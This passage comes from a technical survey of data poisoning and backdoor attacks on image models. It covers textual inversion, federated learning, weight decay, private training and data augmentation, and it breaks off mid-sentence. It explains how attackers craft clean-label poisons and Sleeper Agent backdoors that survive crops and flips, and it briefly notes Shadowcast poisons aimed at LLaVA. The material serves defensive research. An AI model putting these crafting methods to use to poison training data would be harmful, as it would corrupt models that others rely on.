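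In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate in a very different kind of training. Textual inversion teaches an image generator a new object from a few photographs. The user invents a word for the object and trains only the list of numbers that represents the word. To stop others from copying their pictures, people can poison the pictures so that the generator fails to learn the object.

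These poisons are meant to cause general damage, and the protector alters every photograph instead of 1% of a large dataset. Styborski and colleagues used ten objects, with five photographs of each, and an ε of about 16. They scored how closely the generated pictures resembled clean photographs of the object, with higher scores meaning closer resemblance. The table gives the scores after 5,000 training steps at a constant learning rate and a batch size of one.

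| Training photographs | Rate 0.00005 | Rate 0.0005 | Rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Poisoned to raise the generator's training loss | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Poisoned to lower that loss | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Poisoned to resemble an unrelated image internally | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A higher learning rate helped the generator learn from clean photographs but didn't help it recover from the two strongest poisons. Styborski and colleagues also varied the schedule and trained for 1,000 or 10,000 steps. In all 27 combinations, the loss-raising poison kept the score between 0.08 and 0.12. The generator scored as low as 0.11 on clean photographs when the learning rate was too low and the training too short for it to learn much, so it apparently learned almost nothing from the photographs with this poison. The loss-lowering poison was weaker, and the generator's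 best score with it was 0.40, at the highest learning rate and with the longest training.

Stopping training early didn't help either. After 1,000 steps at the middle learning rate, the score was already 0.36 for clean photographs but only 0.09 for those with the loss-raising poison. The generator doesn't seem to learn the object before it learns the poison.

Restricting the noise levels used in training weakened the poisons more than changing the learning rate did. An image generator of this type learns by removing noise from pictures, and the poisons act mainly when there is little noise. Training only on the noisiest 30% of the range raised the score for the loss-raising poison from 0.10 to 0.28. On a larger collection of objects, Styborski and colleagues combined a looser restriction on noise with image compression and a mask that hid the background from the training loss. The average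 score over six poisons rose from 0.21 to 0.46, the same as for ordinary training on clean photographs.

### Learning rates in federated learning

The evidence that learning rate has an effect is stronger in federated learning, where many clients train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages their updates. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) studied attackers who control 10% of the clients and try to plant a backdoor. These attackers can change labels, choose their own training settings and alter the updates they send, so the attacks are not clean-label.

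Most of the experiments trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. Lachnit and Karame changed the honest clients' settings and measured the highest backdoor success that the attackers could reach by adjusting their own corresponding setting. The table shows by how many percentage points this maximum fell for four published attacks.

| Change by honest clients | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
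|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Batch size from 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | not reported |
| Epochs per round from 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 |

Much of this effect probably wouldn't carry over to clean-label poisoning. In federated learning, honest clients can outweigh the attackers by taking longer steps or more of them. If 10% of the clients are malicious and their updates point exactly opposite to the honest ones, the malicious updates must be more than nine times as long to outweigh them. But a victim who trains alone on a poisoned dataset has only one learning rate, which scales the gradients of clean and poisoned images equally.

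Lachnit and Karame also argue that high learning rates and small batches regularise training, making the model less likely to memorise a backdoor. This effect could also apply to a victim training alone, but their experiments don't separate it from the effect of honest clients taking longer steps.

Lachnit and Karame's survey of 15 attack papers shows that an attack can look more durable under its published settings than under other reasonable ones, so success rates need to be compared with caution. In the published setup for A3FL, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame used a constant rate of 0.02 instead, backdoor success after the attack fell by about 42%, and ordinary accuracy fell by up to 9.7%.

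### Choosing these settings as a defence

Lachnit and Karame searched for settings that honest clients could use against all four attacks. They recommend an initial learning rate of 0.15, a batch size of 32 and ten epochs per round, with ordinary momentum and weight decay. Against Chameleon, with no other defence, backdoor success fell from 72.3% to 12.3% even when the attackers retuned all their settings in response. Accuracy on ordinary images during the attack fell from 88.9% to 84.7%. For A3FL, success during the attack fell by only 10.3 points, but the backdoor faded much sooner after the attackers left.

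A victim training alone can't count on that second benefit, because the poisons stay in the dataset until training ends. But the victim chooses the training settings after the attacker has crafted the poisons, so a clean-label attacker has to guess them. Federated attackers, by contrast, see the honest clients' settings and can adjust their own. A clean-label attacker who expects victims to use a particular defence can still craft the poisons with that defence's settings.

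The victim also can't easily find out which settings work, because targeted poisons barely affect overall accuracy and the victim doesn't know which image to check. Lachnit and Karame describe a tool by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov that avoids this problem for centralised training. It simulates a simple attack and estimates how much data the attacker would have to poison under each choice of settings. But the simulated attacker doesn't adapt to the settings, and a setting that stops a simple attack may not stop MetaPoison or gradient matching.

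A change that doesn't reduce accuracy may still be worth making. Lachnit and Karame found that honest clients could raise the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.2 with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Larger losses of accuracy are harder to justify against targeted clean-label poisons, because these survived so well in the MetaPoison sweep. On CIFAR-10, losing four percentage points of accuracy means misclassifying 400 more of the 10,000 test images in exchange for an uncertain reduction in the risk to one unknown image.

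## Weight decay, gradient clipping and gradient noise

A targeted poison needs the model to bend its class boundary to suit a few examples. Regularisation discourages this, so it should make a model harder to poison. This can be proved for simple models, but the amount of weight decay ordinarily used on deep networks has not stopped the strongest attacks.

### How much weight decay can guarantee

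Suppose the victim minimises its average training loss plus a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. This is the L2 penalty, and in plain SGD it has the same effect as weight decay of strength $\lambda$. Suppose also that the loss is convex, as it is in logistic regression, and that no single example's gradient is longer than $G$. If an attacker changes $P$ of the $N$ examples, the average gradient at the old solution moves away from zero by at most $2PG/N$. The penalty makes the total loss curve upwards by at least $\lambda$ in every direction, so the new solution can't be far from the old one:

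$$\|\theta_{\text{poisoned}}-\theta_{\text{clean}}\|\le\frac{2PG}{N\lambda}$$

Doubling the penalty halves the bound on how far the poisons can move the weights, but the bound is very weak at ordinary settings. With a 1% budget and a weight decay of 0.0005, it is $0.02\,G/0.0005=40\,G$. In a logistic regression whose inputs have length one, $G$ is at most one, so the poisons could change an image's score by up to 40, where a score of 5 already means more than 99% confidence.

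The bound doesn't cover deep networks, because their loss isn't convex. Batch normalisation weakens the argument further. If a layer's output goes straight into batch normalisation, shrinking all of that layer's weights by the same factor leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so it doesn't by itself smooth the boundary.

In experiments by Geiping and colleagues, gradient matching succeeded on about 90% of ResNet-18 victims trained with a weight decay of 0.0005. These experiments had no comparison group without weight decay, so it may have reduced the success rate somewhat. MetaPoison also remained effective against victims trained with weight decay.

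### Re-tuning the penalty on trusted data

A much stronger penalty can reduce the effect of poisoning, at least against other kinds of poisoning. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, give a small example with 32 training points in two classes and one poison with the wrong label. The poison moved the boundary of a logistic regression well away from its original position when there was no penalty, but hardly moved it with a penalty of 20.

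They also placed the poison at many positions and, for each one, found the penalty that gave the lowest error on a separate set of clean points. The best penalty was largest where the poison could do the most damage. A victim with some trusted data can therefore respond to an attack by retuning the penalty, even without knowing which examples are poisoned.

An attacker who expects this has to solve a different problem. If $\mathcal L_{\text{trust}}$ is the loss on the trusted data, the attacker chooses poisons $D_p$ to raise it while the victim chooses $\lambda$ to lower it:

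$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{D_p}\ \mathcal L_{\text{trust}}(\theta^*)\quad\text{with}\quad\theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\Big[\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(D_p,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2\Big]$$

Earlier analyses held the penalty weight $\lambda$ fixed, so only the attacker optimised in the outer problem. In one of them, Xiao and colleagues concluded that regularised linear classifiers were very vulnerable. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider that conclusion too pessimistic, because a victim who re-tuned $\lambda$ would not keep the value that suited clean data.

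*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) tested this more fully on three two-class problems: handwritten 0s versus 8s, trousers versus pullovers, and CIFAR-10 airplanes versus frogs. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 (35%) of the 5,000 images in each training set. The victim also had 500 trusted images, or 1,000 for airplanes versus frogs. The attacker knew everything, including the trusted images, and wanted to raise the overall error rate.

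For logistic regression, poisoning raised the error sharply when the victim used no weight penalty or one chosen on clean data. A large fixed penalty kept the increase moderate but made the classifier less accurate when there was no attack, especially on airplanes and frogs. Re-tuning the penalty also kept the increase moderate, with little or no loss of accuracy on clean data. The re-tuned penalty grew with the number of poisons and then levelled off. An L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, helped about as much.

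With a re-tuned penalty, a larger trusted set lowered the victim's error for airplanes and frogs but raised it for the digits and the clothes. More trusted data could hurt the victim because the attacker used the same images to craft the poisons.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that regularisation helped small neural networks even more than it helped logistic regression. The networks had two hidden layers and at most about 200,000 weights. When each layer had its own penalty, the penalties for the later layers grew faster as the poisoning increased, which suggests that the attack mainly changed those layers. Tuning the penalty by cross-validation on clean data would have taken too much computation, so the experiments compared the re-tuned penalty only with no penalty and a large fixed one.

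An early version of the work, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), reports test errors for a small network that classified 512 photographs of dogs and fish from InceptionV3 features. With a regularisation penalty of about 0.0003, the error rose to 12% when 16.6% of the training data was poisoned. With a penalty of 40, the error stayed roughly constant but was higher than necessary on clean data. Re-tuning the penalty gave the lowest error without an attack, and under attack the error stopped rising once about 10% of the data was poisoned.

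The weaker penalty, 0.0003, is close to the weight decay that victims in the image-poisoning experiments used. The penalty that worked was more than 100,000 times as large. The comparison is rough because a penalty's effect depends on the scale of the loss and the features, but it suggests that ordinary weight decay is at the weak end of the range.

These results don't carry over directly to clean-label attacks on deep networks. The poisons had flipped labels, their pixels could take any valid value, and they made up a far larger share of the data than the usual 1%. The attacks also aimed to cause general damage, which raises the error on the trusted images, so a victim who re-tunes the penalty strengthens it. A targeted poison leaves that error almost unchanged, so the victim would choose about the same penalty as on clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues left targeted attacks to future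 work.

### Settings that keep a model accurate but block a backdoor

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, looked for settings that let a model learn its ordinary task but not a backdoor. They gave the poisoned examples an adjustable weight $\beta$ in training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\|\theta\|^2$$

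At $\beta=0$ the poisons have no effect on training, and at $\beta=1$ they count as much as any other data. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on test images that carry the trigger as $\beta$ increases. A steep drop near zero means the model learns the backdoor easily. For simple models, the victim can compute this initial slope without retraining, so comparing settings takes little compute, but the victim needs examples of the poison.

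In most of their experiments, Cinà and colleagues trained simple classifiers on pairs of classes, with 1,500 training images per pair. The classifiers were logistic regression, ridge classifiers and support vector machines, some with curved decision boundaries. They took raw pixels as input for handwritten digits and features from a frozen AlexNet for photographs. In the main comparisons, 10% of the training images had a trigger and a changed label, so these weren't clean-label attacks either.

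They found a range of settings in which a classifier was accurate on clean images but usually ignored the trigger. For the curved SVMs, these settings combined a strong penalty with a smooth boundary. The linear classifiers' weights grew as the classifiers learned the backdoor, and a strong penalty limits this growth. But one sentence in the paper puts this range at low regularisation for linear classifiers, which contradicts the paper's general conclusion. The range shrank when the trigger was larger or more visible.

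The evidence for deep networks is much weaker. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained networks on ten classes of photographs, varying the number of epochs but not the weight decay. Shorter training also acts as regularisation because it gives the network less time to fit unusual examples.

| Network | Share poisoned | Backdoor success, 10 epochs | Backdoor success, 50 epochs | Clean accuracy, 10 epochs | Clean accuracy, 50 epochs |
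|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 41.6% | 52.6% | 95.9% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 72.0% | 80.7% | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 95.7% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 98.3% | 98.9% |

With 5% of the data poisoned, stopping after 10 epochs lowered backdoor success by 9 to 11 percentage points and accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points. With 15% poisoned, it lowered backdoor success by less than a point. Some of the simple classifiers were both accurate and resistant, but none of these networks was.

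### Clipping and noising each example's gradient

Weight decay acts on the weights, whichever examples pushed them there. A victim can also limit the influence of each example directly. Differentially private training, which researchers developed to stop models from revealing individual training records, does this in two steps. It shortens any example's gradient $g_i$ that is longer than a limit $C$, and then adds random noise to the sum:

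$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i\,\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)+\sigma C\,z\right]$$

Here $z$ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets the noise strength. A poison can contribute at most $C/B$ to the length of a step, however unusual it is.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, proposed clipping gradients and adding noise to them as a general defence against poisoning. In their measurements, the gradients of poisons tended to be larger than those of clean examples and to point in a different direction. The difference in size was greater when they retrained an existing model, because that model already fitted the clean data and so clean examples produced small gradients.

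Clipping helps most when the poisons' gradients are unusually long. If 1% of the examples are poisons and their gradients are ten times as long as the others, they supply about 9% of the total gradient length. Clipping every gradient to the ordinary length reduces their share to 1%. If the poisons' gradients are no longer than those of clean images, clipping leaves their share unchanged.

Hong and colleagues tested the defence on a classifier for photographs of dresses and coats, adding up to 40 poisons for every 100 clean images. When the poisons were images with randomly flipped labels, accuracy fell by 2.8% of its original value in ordinary training and by 1.1% with the best clipping limit. Against a stronger attack meant to lower overall accuracy, clipping didn't help, and a tight limit increased the accuracy loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. Adding noise gave no further benefit against either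 attack.

They also tested feature collision on models that the victim retrained. Gradient clipping and noise stopped the single-poison attack and forced the attacker to use more poisons in the multi-poison attack. An already trained model misclassifies a colliding poison, so the poison's gradient is large and clipping shrinks it. Gradient matching aligns only the direction of the gradients, so clipping is likely to weaken it less.

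### What a privacy guarantee would require

Differential privacy comes with a guarantee that holds for any attack. Take two training sets that differ in one example. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that the probability of any training outcome differs between them by a factor of at most $e^{\alpha}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means stronger privacy. If the attacker changes $P$ examples, the factors multiply to $e^{P\alpha}$. Let $q$ be the probability that a victim does not give the target the attacker's label. Then

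$$q_{\text{poisoned}}\ge e^{-P\alpha}\,q_{\text{clean}}$$

*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) quotes a more general form of this result, which Ma, Zhu and Hsu proved in 2019. With 500 poisons, the result guarantees very little unless $\alpha$ is tiny. At $\alpha=0.01$ and with $q_{\text{clean}}$ close to one, the attack could succeed up to 99.3% of the time, because $e^{-5}\approx0.007$. To guarantee a success rate below 40%, the victim would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.001, whereas privacy researchers already regard $\alpha=1$ as strong.

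The guarantee covers the worst possible attack, and Borgnia and colleagues note that the defence usually works better in practice than this worst-case bound. Hong and colleagues also saw some benefit at settings that gave no meaningful privacy. Researchers therefore have to measure how well clipping and noise stop a particular attack.

### The cost in accuracy

Geiping and colleagues tested differentially private training on CIFAR-10 against gradient matching with a 1% budget and ε = 16. Enough noise weakened the attack, but pushing its success rate below 15% lowered the victim's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. They expected private training to be even harder on ImageNet.

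The noise has to be so strong because it partly cancels itself out over many steps, while the poisons' pushes add up. If the poisons push the weights by an average amount $m$ per step in the direction that helps the attacker, their total push after $K$ equal steps is $Km$. Noise with standard deviation $s$ per step in that direction adds up to only about $\sqrt K\,s$. The victims took about 15,600 steps, so the noise in each step would have to be about 125 times as large as the poisons' push to match its total effect. Noise of that size also hides weak but genuine patterns in the clean images, which lowers accuracy. The figure of 125 is rough because the real direction changes during training.

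Milder noise preserves accuracy better but may have almost no effect on the poisons. Borgnia and colleagues tested gradient matching in the same setup with a noise level of 0.01, and the attack succeeded 86.25% of the time. It succeeded roughly 90% of the time without this defence, and the difference could easily be due to chance. They describe the 86.25% as an average over 20 trials, but 20 trials that each succeed or fail can't produce that figure. It is exactly 69 out of 80, which would fit ten targets with eight victims each.

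This experiment was also a weak test of clipping. Borgnia and colleagues clipped the average gradient of each batch instead of each example's gradient, because per-example clipping doesn't work with ResNet-18's batch normalisation layers. Clipping the average shortens the whole step but doesn't change the poisons' share of it. A victim who wanted to clip each example's gradient would first have to replace the batch normalisation layers.

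Although the noise is random, an adaptive attacker can prepare for it by training the surrogate with the same clipping and noise, so that the surrogate's weights are closer to the victim's. When Borgnia and colleagues compared defences against adaptive gradient matching, strong data augmentation balanced accuracy and protection better than clipping the gradients and adding noise to them.

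## Why random crops and flips leave poisons working

Most people who train image classifiers randomly crop and flip their images to improve accuracy. Huang and colleagues crafted their MetaPoison poisons without crops or flips, so victims who used them rarely trained on a poison in the form the attacker had computed. The attack still lost only some of its success, which Huang and colleagues called "surprising" because such large changes to the images might have cancelled the poisons' effect. Geiping and colleagues found that crops and flips can cut the success rate of gradient matching by two thirds, but that an attacker who plans for them loses very little of that success.

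### What a crop does to a poison

CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high. In the usual procedure, the victim adds a black border four pixels wide, which makes the image 40 pixels square, and then cuts out a 32-pixel square at a random position. The square has nine possible horizontal positions and nine vertical ones. The victim also mirrors the result half the time, so each image has

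$$9\times9\times2=162$$

equally likely versions, and only one of them is the image as the attacker crafted it. Over 200 epochs, a victim sees that version of a given poison 1.2 times on average, and about 29% of the poisons never appear in it at all. Over the 40 epochs that Geiping and colleagues used, about 78% never do.

Most of each poison stays in the picture, however. The average shift is 20/9, or about 2.2 pixels, in each direction, so the average crop keeps this share of the pixels:

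$$\left(1-\frac{20/9}{32}\right)^2\approx0.87$$

Even the most extreme crop, which shifts the image by four pixels both ways, keeps 77%. A flip keeps them all.

A poison can keep most of its pixels after a crop or flip and still lose its effect if that effect depends on where the pixels are. A simple model might multiply each pixel by a fixed weight and add up the results. The attacker raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. If the victim then shifts the image by one pixel, each change is multiplied by a neighbouring pixel's weight instead. When neighbouring weights are unrelated, the changes hurt the attacker as often as they help. Only the unaltered image still works, so across random crops and flips the poison keeps less than 1% of its effect on average, despite keeping 87% of its pixels.

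Coarser patterns lose less of their effect in this model. Suppose the weights and the poison form matching stripes that repeat every $\lambda$ pixels. Ignoring the edges, a shift of $d$ pixels across the stripes multiplies the poison's effect by $\cos(2\pi d/\lambda)$. Averaged over the nine possible shifts, the poison keeps 88% of its effect if the stripes repeat every 32 pixels and 56% if they repeat every 16. At eight pixels, the average effect is slightly negative. A poison can survive crops if its pattern is coarse enough that a shift of a few pixels makes little difference, or if the network responds to the pattern wherever it appears.

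### Why the poisons might survive

Convolutional networks, which Huang and colleagues used, do respond to patterns in much the same way wherever they appear. A convolutional layer slides the same small filters across the whole image. If $T_s$ stands for a shift by $s$ pixels and $f$ for the layer, then away from the edges

$$f(T_s x)=T_s f(x)$$

so shifting the image merely shifts the layer's output. ResNets average each feature over all positions before the last layer, which removes most of the remaining dependence on position. The same reasoning applies to the training gradient, through which a poison acts. A filter's gradient is a sum of contributions from every position, and a shift moves these contributions around without changing their sum.

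Real networks have this property only approximately, because they also shrink the image as they process it. The version of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 halves the width three times, so the equation holds exactly through the whole network only when the shift is a multiple of eight pixels. The victim's crops shift the image by at most four. The six-layer network that Geiping and colleagues used doesn't average over positions before its last layer. That layer receives 256 features from each cell of a three-by-three grid and can weight each cell differently. But each cell covers a region about ten pixels wide, so a shift of two or three pixels leaves most of a pattern in the same cell.

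Convolution doesn't explain why poisons survive flips, because a filter that detects a stripe slanting to the left doesn't detect one slanting to the right. Photographs contain both, so a network probably learns filters for both, but neither team measured whether mirrored poisons push the weights in the same direction as the originals. If mirrored poisons do nothing, the attack would lose only about as much as it would from halving the number of poisons, since the victim leaves half the images unflipped. In *Sleeper Agent*, the backdoor based on gradient matching, cutting the poisons from 500 to 250 lowered the success rate from 85.27% to 72.48%.

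Repeating the experiment on a vision transformer could test the convolution explanation. These networks cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a unit, so even a small shift changes the contents of every patch. In *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peery (2023) noted that researchers had tested poisoning methods on ResNets but not on vision transformers, and adapted Witches' Brew to attack the transformer DeiT.

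*Shadowcast* (2024) provides some indirect evidence from poisons that target LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images and processes them with a vision transformer. The attacker crafted the poisons without augmentation, but they remained effective on every task when the victim fine-tuned the model with random resizing and cropping. Convolution therefore can't be the only thing that lets poisons survive crops. However, the victim started from pre-trained weights, and the pre-trained transformer may already have learned to tolerate shifts, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained from scratch.

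Crops and flips also leave the poison's full change on every pixel that stays in the picture, and the image keeps its label. Resizing does more damage because it blends neighbouring pixels. If a pattern alternates between +8 and −8 from one pixel to the next, averaging each pair of neighbours erases it, whereas a crop that shifts the image by a whole number of pixels leaves it intact. These effects follow from how the operations work, but they don't explain why the pattern still works in its new position.

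Part of a MetaPoison poison doesn't depend on pixel position. Besides changing individual pixels, Huang and colleagues recolour each image with a function that depends only on a pixel's colour, so two pixels of the same colour change in the same way. Cropping or flipping a recoloured image gives the same picture as recolouring a cropped or flipped one, so the recolouring survives both. Huang and colleagues didn't test crops and flips with and without recolouring, so how much it contributes is unknown. It probably isn't essential, because Geiping and colleagues ran MetaPoison, apparently without recolouring, and it still succeeded on 42.5% of ResNet-18 victims trained on cropped and flipped images.

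Poisons may also survive augmentation because the victim uses each one many times. Augmentation changes a poison's average effect on the weights and makes the effect vary from one use to the next. Over 200 epochs, a victim uses 500 poisons a total of 100,000 times, so the variation largely averages out, much as gradient noise does. But repetition can't restore an average effect that the crops have removed. In the model with fixed pixel weights, a fine pattern has almost no average effect, however many epochs the victim trains for.

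### What happens with a single surrogate

MetaPoison crafts its poisons on 24 surrogate models, which may be another reason they survive. A pattern that works on many networks might depend less on the exact position of each pixel. Geiping and colleagues ran a relevant experiment with the same budget, ε, ten targets and eight victims per target as in their other tests of gradient matching on ResNet-18.

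| Surrogate models | Attacker augments poisons while crafting | Victim augments | Success rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 100.00% | 0.00 |
| 1 | no | yes | 32.50% | 12.27 |
| 8 | no | no | 78.75% | 11.77 |
| 1 | yes | yes | 91.25% | 6.14 |

Poisons crafted on one model without augmentation worked on all 80 victim models trained without augmentation, but on only 26 of the 80 trained with it. When the attacker also used crops and flips during crafting, the poisons worked on 73 of 80. The drop from 80 to 26 is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 73 and 80 could be.

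Augmentation could weaken a poison by moving its pattern or by making the victim a better classifier that is harder to fool. The first effect seems to have been much larger in this experiment, because preparing the poisons for crops and flips restored nearly all of the attack's success even though the victims still had whatever benefit augmentation gives a classifier. The table doesn't show whether the surrogates were trained with augmentation, so part of the 67.5-point drop could come from a difference between the surrogate's weights and the victim's.

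Some sets of poisons must have survived crops and flips much better than others, because a standard error of 12.27 points across ten targets implies a standard deviation of about 39 points between targets. If crops and flips had weakened the attack equally for every target, the standard deviation would have been only about 17 points with eight victims trained per target.

These results make it harder to attribute the poisons' survival to the number of surrogates. Poisons crafted on one model worked on every unaugmented victim, even though each victim started from new random weights. Most of them still failed when the victim moved their pixels, so an attack can transfer well to new networks without being robust to shifts.

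The row with eight surrogates is hard to interpret, so it doesn't clearly show whether more models help. Geiping and colleagues say in the caption that augmentation during crafting can replace an ensemble of eight surrogates used together. The table as printed doesn't support this, because the victims in the eight-model test didn't crop or flip their images. The row would also mean that going from one surrogate to eight lowered the success rate from 100% to 78.75%, although the paper describes the benefit of ensembles as modest but consistent.

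A misprint would explain both problems. If the victims in the eight-model test did train with augmentation, the ensemble raised the success rate from 32.5% to 78.75%, and augmentation during crafting raised it to 91.25% with only one model. The caption would then make sense. But an early version of the paper and a later one both show the row without victim augmentation, so a misprint is only a plausible guess. If there was one, the row is the best evidence that crafting on many models helps poisons survive crops and flips, and it would explain much of MetaPoison's result. If the table is correct as printed, there is no direct evidence that crafting on many models has this effect.

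Extra surrogates seem to help less once the attacker crafts poisons with augmentation. On the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, using four surrogates instead of one raised the success rate of gradient matching on ResNet-18 from 45% to 55% at ε = 8. In *Sleeper Agent*, four surrogates raised the rate from 63.49% to 74.81% without retraining, and from 85.27% to 88.45% with it. Each gain is small enough to be chance, though all three are positive.

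How long MetaPoison's surrogates have trained might matter as well as how many there are. Some have trained for only a few epochs, and networks tend to learn coarse patterns before fine ones. Poisons that have to work on these surrogates may therefore contain coarser patterns, which survive small shifts better. Gradient matching, by contrast, uses a fully trained surrogate. Huang and colleagues didn't test this idea, and a simple first test would be to compare how coarse the patterns are in the two kinds of poison.

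### Crafting with crops and flips

Geiping and colleagues call their remedy differentiable data augmentation. The attacker applies random crops and flips to the poisons during crafting and works out how each pixel of the original image affects the result. Each update of the poisons now has four steps:

1. Draw a random shift for each poison, and mirror some of the poisons.
2. Build the shifted image. For each of its pixels, find the matching point in the original poison. If that point falls between pixels, take a weighted average of the four nearest ones.
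3. Measure the gradient alignment on the shifted images instead of the originals.
4. Trace the result back through the surrogate and the shift to the original pixels, and adjust those within ε.

Each of the 250 updates uses new shifts and flips. If $a_i$ is the random alteration of poison $i$, the attacker is in effect minimising an average over the versions that a victim might see:

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal C}\ \mathbb E_a\Big[1-\cos\Big(g_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\ \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal L\big(F(a_i(x_i+\Delta_i),\theta),\,y_i\big)\Big)\Big]$$

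The fourth step is straightforward because a crop or a flip only moves pixels or averages them. It can be written as a matrix $A_i$ that multiplies the list of pixel values. If $h_i$ is the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels of the shifted image, the gradient with respect to the original pixels is

$$A_i^{\top}h_i$$

The transposed matrix maps each adjustment in the augmented copy back to the matching pixel in the original. If the surrogate's gradient indicates that a pixel should be brighter in a copy shifted two pixels to the right, the attacker brightens the pixel two places to the left of that position in the original. Pixels outside the crop receive no adjustment in that update.

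Averaging over augmented versions of an image changes which patterns the attacker chooses. Suppose one pattern improves the alignment by 1 in the original version and has no effect in the other 161, so its average benefit is 1/162, or about 0.006. Another improves the alignment by 0.1 in every version, so its average benefit is 0.1. An attacker who crafts without augmentation prefers the first pattern because it is ten times as good on the original image, but an attacker who crafts with augmentation prefers the second because it is about 16 times as good on average.

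Random crops and flips add little computation because each update still uses a single surrogate, and moving pixels takes far less work than computing gradients through the network. In contrast, an eight-model ensemble requires the attacker to train eight networks and compute gradients through all of them.

The attacker doesn't have to try every crop and flip of every image. The ImageNet setup of Geiping and colleagues uses images 224 pixels wide with a 28-pixel border, which allows 57 crop positions in each direction and, with flips, 6,498 versions of each image. The 250 updates in one crafting run can cover at most 4% of a given poison's versions. Over 40 epochs, a victim has less than a 1% chance of seeing a given poison exactly as crafted. Yet gradient matching reached its 80% success rate on ImageNet in this setup.

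The poisons must therefore work under many shifts that the attacker never tried on them. This is easier than it may sound, because a one-pixel shift changes a 224-pixel image very little and the average crop keeps about 88% of the pixels. But it does show that the attacker needs to try only a sample of the possible shifts.

*Sleeper Agent* uses the same technique and also varies the position of the trigger patch. The most basic version of the attack succeeded on 19.25% of patched images when the patch was always in the bottom right-hand corner, and on 33.95% when its position was random. Varying the position may have forced the poisons to rely on patterns that work anywhere in the image. A simpler possibility is that a corner patch usually covers background, while a randomly placed one more often covers part of the object and makes it harder to recognise. The experiment doesn't separate these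 two effects.

### When crops and flips weaken an attack

Geiping and colleagues' full method, which includes augmentation during crafting, is robust to data augmentation, as they said in a conference talk, but gradient matching on its own is not. Standard augmentation most clearly protects a victim when the poisons were crafted on a single model without crops or flips.

Poisons don't always have to be crafted with augmentation to survive it. The *Shadowcast* poisons stayed effective when augmentation was used in the victim's training but not in crafting, and adding the same resizing and cropping to crafting made them more effective still. Poisons may survive augmentation more easily in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, because the victim starts with features that already tolerate shifts. Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests of older attacks add little evidence, because they changed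 augmentation together with other settings.

An attack can also do worse when the attacker expects augmentation that the victim doesn't use, as in the car experiments by Chen and colleagues. Geiping and colleagues didn't test that case. In both studies, the attack did much better when the attacker had guessed the victim's augmentation correctly, so 32.5% isn't the success rate to expect against every victim that crops and flips.

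This guess is easy for the attacker because crops and flips are standard practice for CIFAR-10, and the attacker doesn't need to know which random shifts the victim will draw. A victim could use an unusual range of shifts. With a border of eight pixels rather than four, each image would have 578 versions, and the average crop would keep about 75% of the original pixels. Geiping and colleagues compared victims only with and without augmentation, so their results don't show how well poisons prepared for shifts of up to four pixels would survive shifts of up to eight.

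## Augmentations that mix, mask or denoise images

Crops and flips move a poison's pattern but don't change its strength or its label, and an attacker who plans for them loses little. Other augmentations fade the pattern, cut pieces out of it or redraw the whole image. Many victims have reason to use some of these even if they aren't worried about poisoning, because they can improve accuracy. *CutMix* (2019) reports that pasting patches from one image into another raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 2.28 percentage points.

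### Four ways to blend or hide an image

Mixup, introduced in *mixup* (2017), trains a network on weighted averages of images. With $k$ images in a blend and non-negative weights $w_j$ that add up to one, the victim trains on

$$\hat x=\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,x_j,\qquad \hat y=\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,y_j$$

Ordinary mixup blends two images, and Borgnia and colleagues also tried blending four. If a blend is 70% dog and 30% ship, the network should give "dog" a probability of 70% and "ship" 30%.

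CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label between the two images' classes in proportion to area. Cutout paints a random rectangle black and keeps the label. MaxUp makes several altered versions of each image and trains only on the one with the highest loss. Borgnia and colleagues combined MaxUp with cutout, so their victim trained on whichever of four cutout versions of each image had the highest loss.

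### What blending does to a poison

In a four-way blend with equal weights, a pixel change of 16 shrinks to 4, and a poisoned dog contributes only a quarter of the label. With a 1% budget, the share of blends that contain at least one poison is

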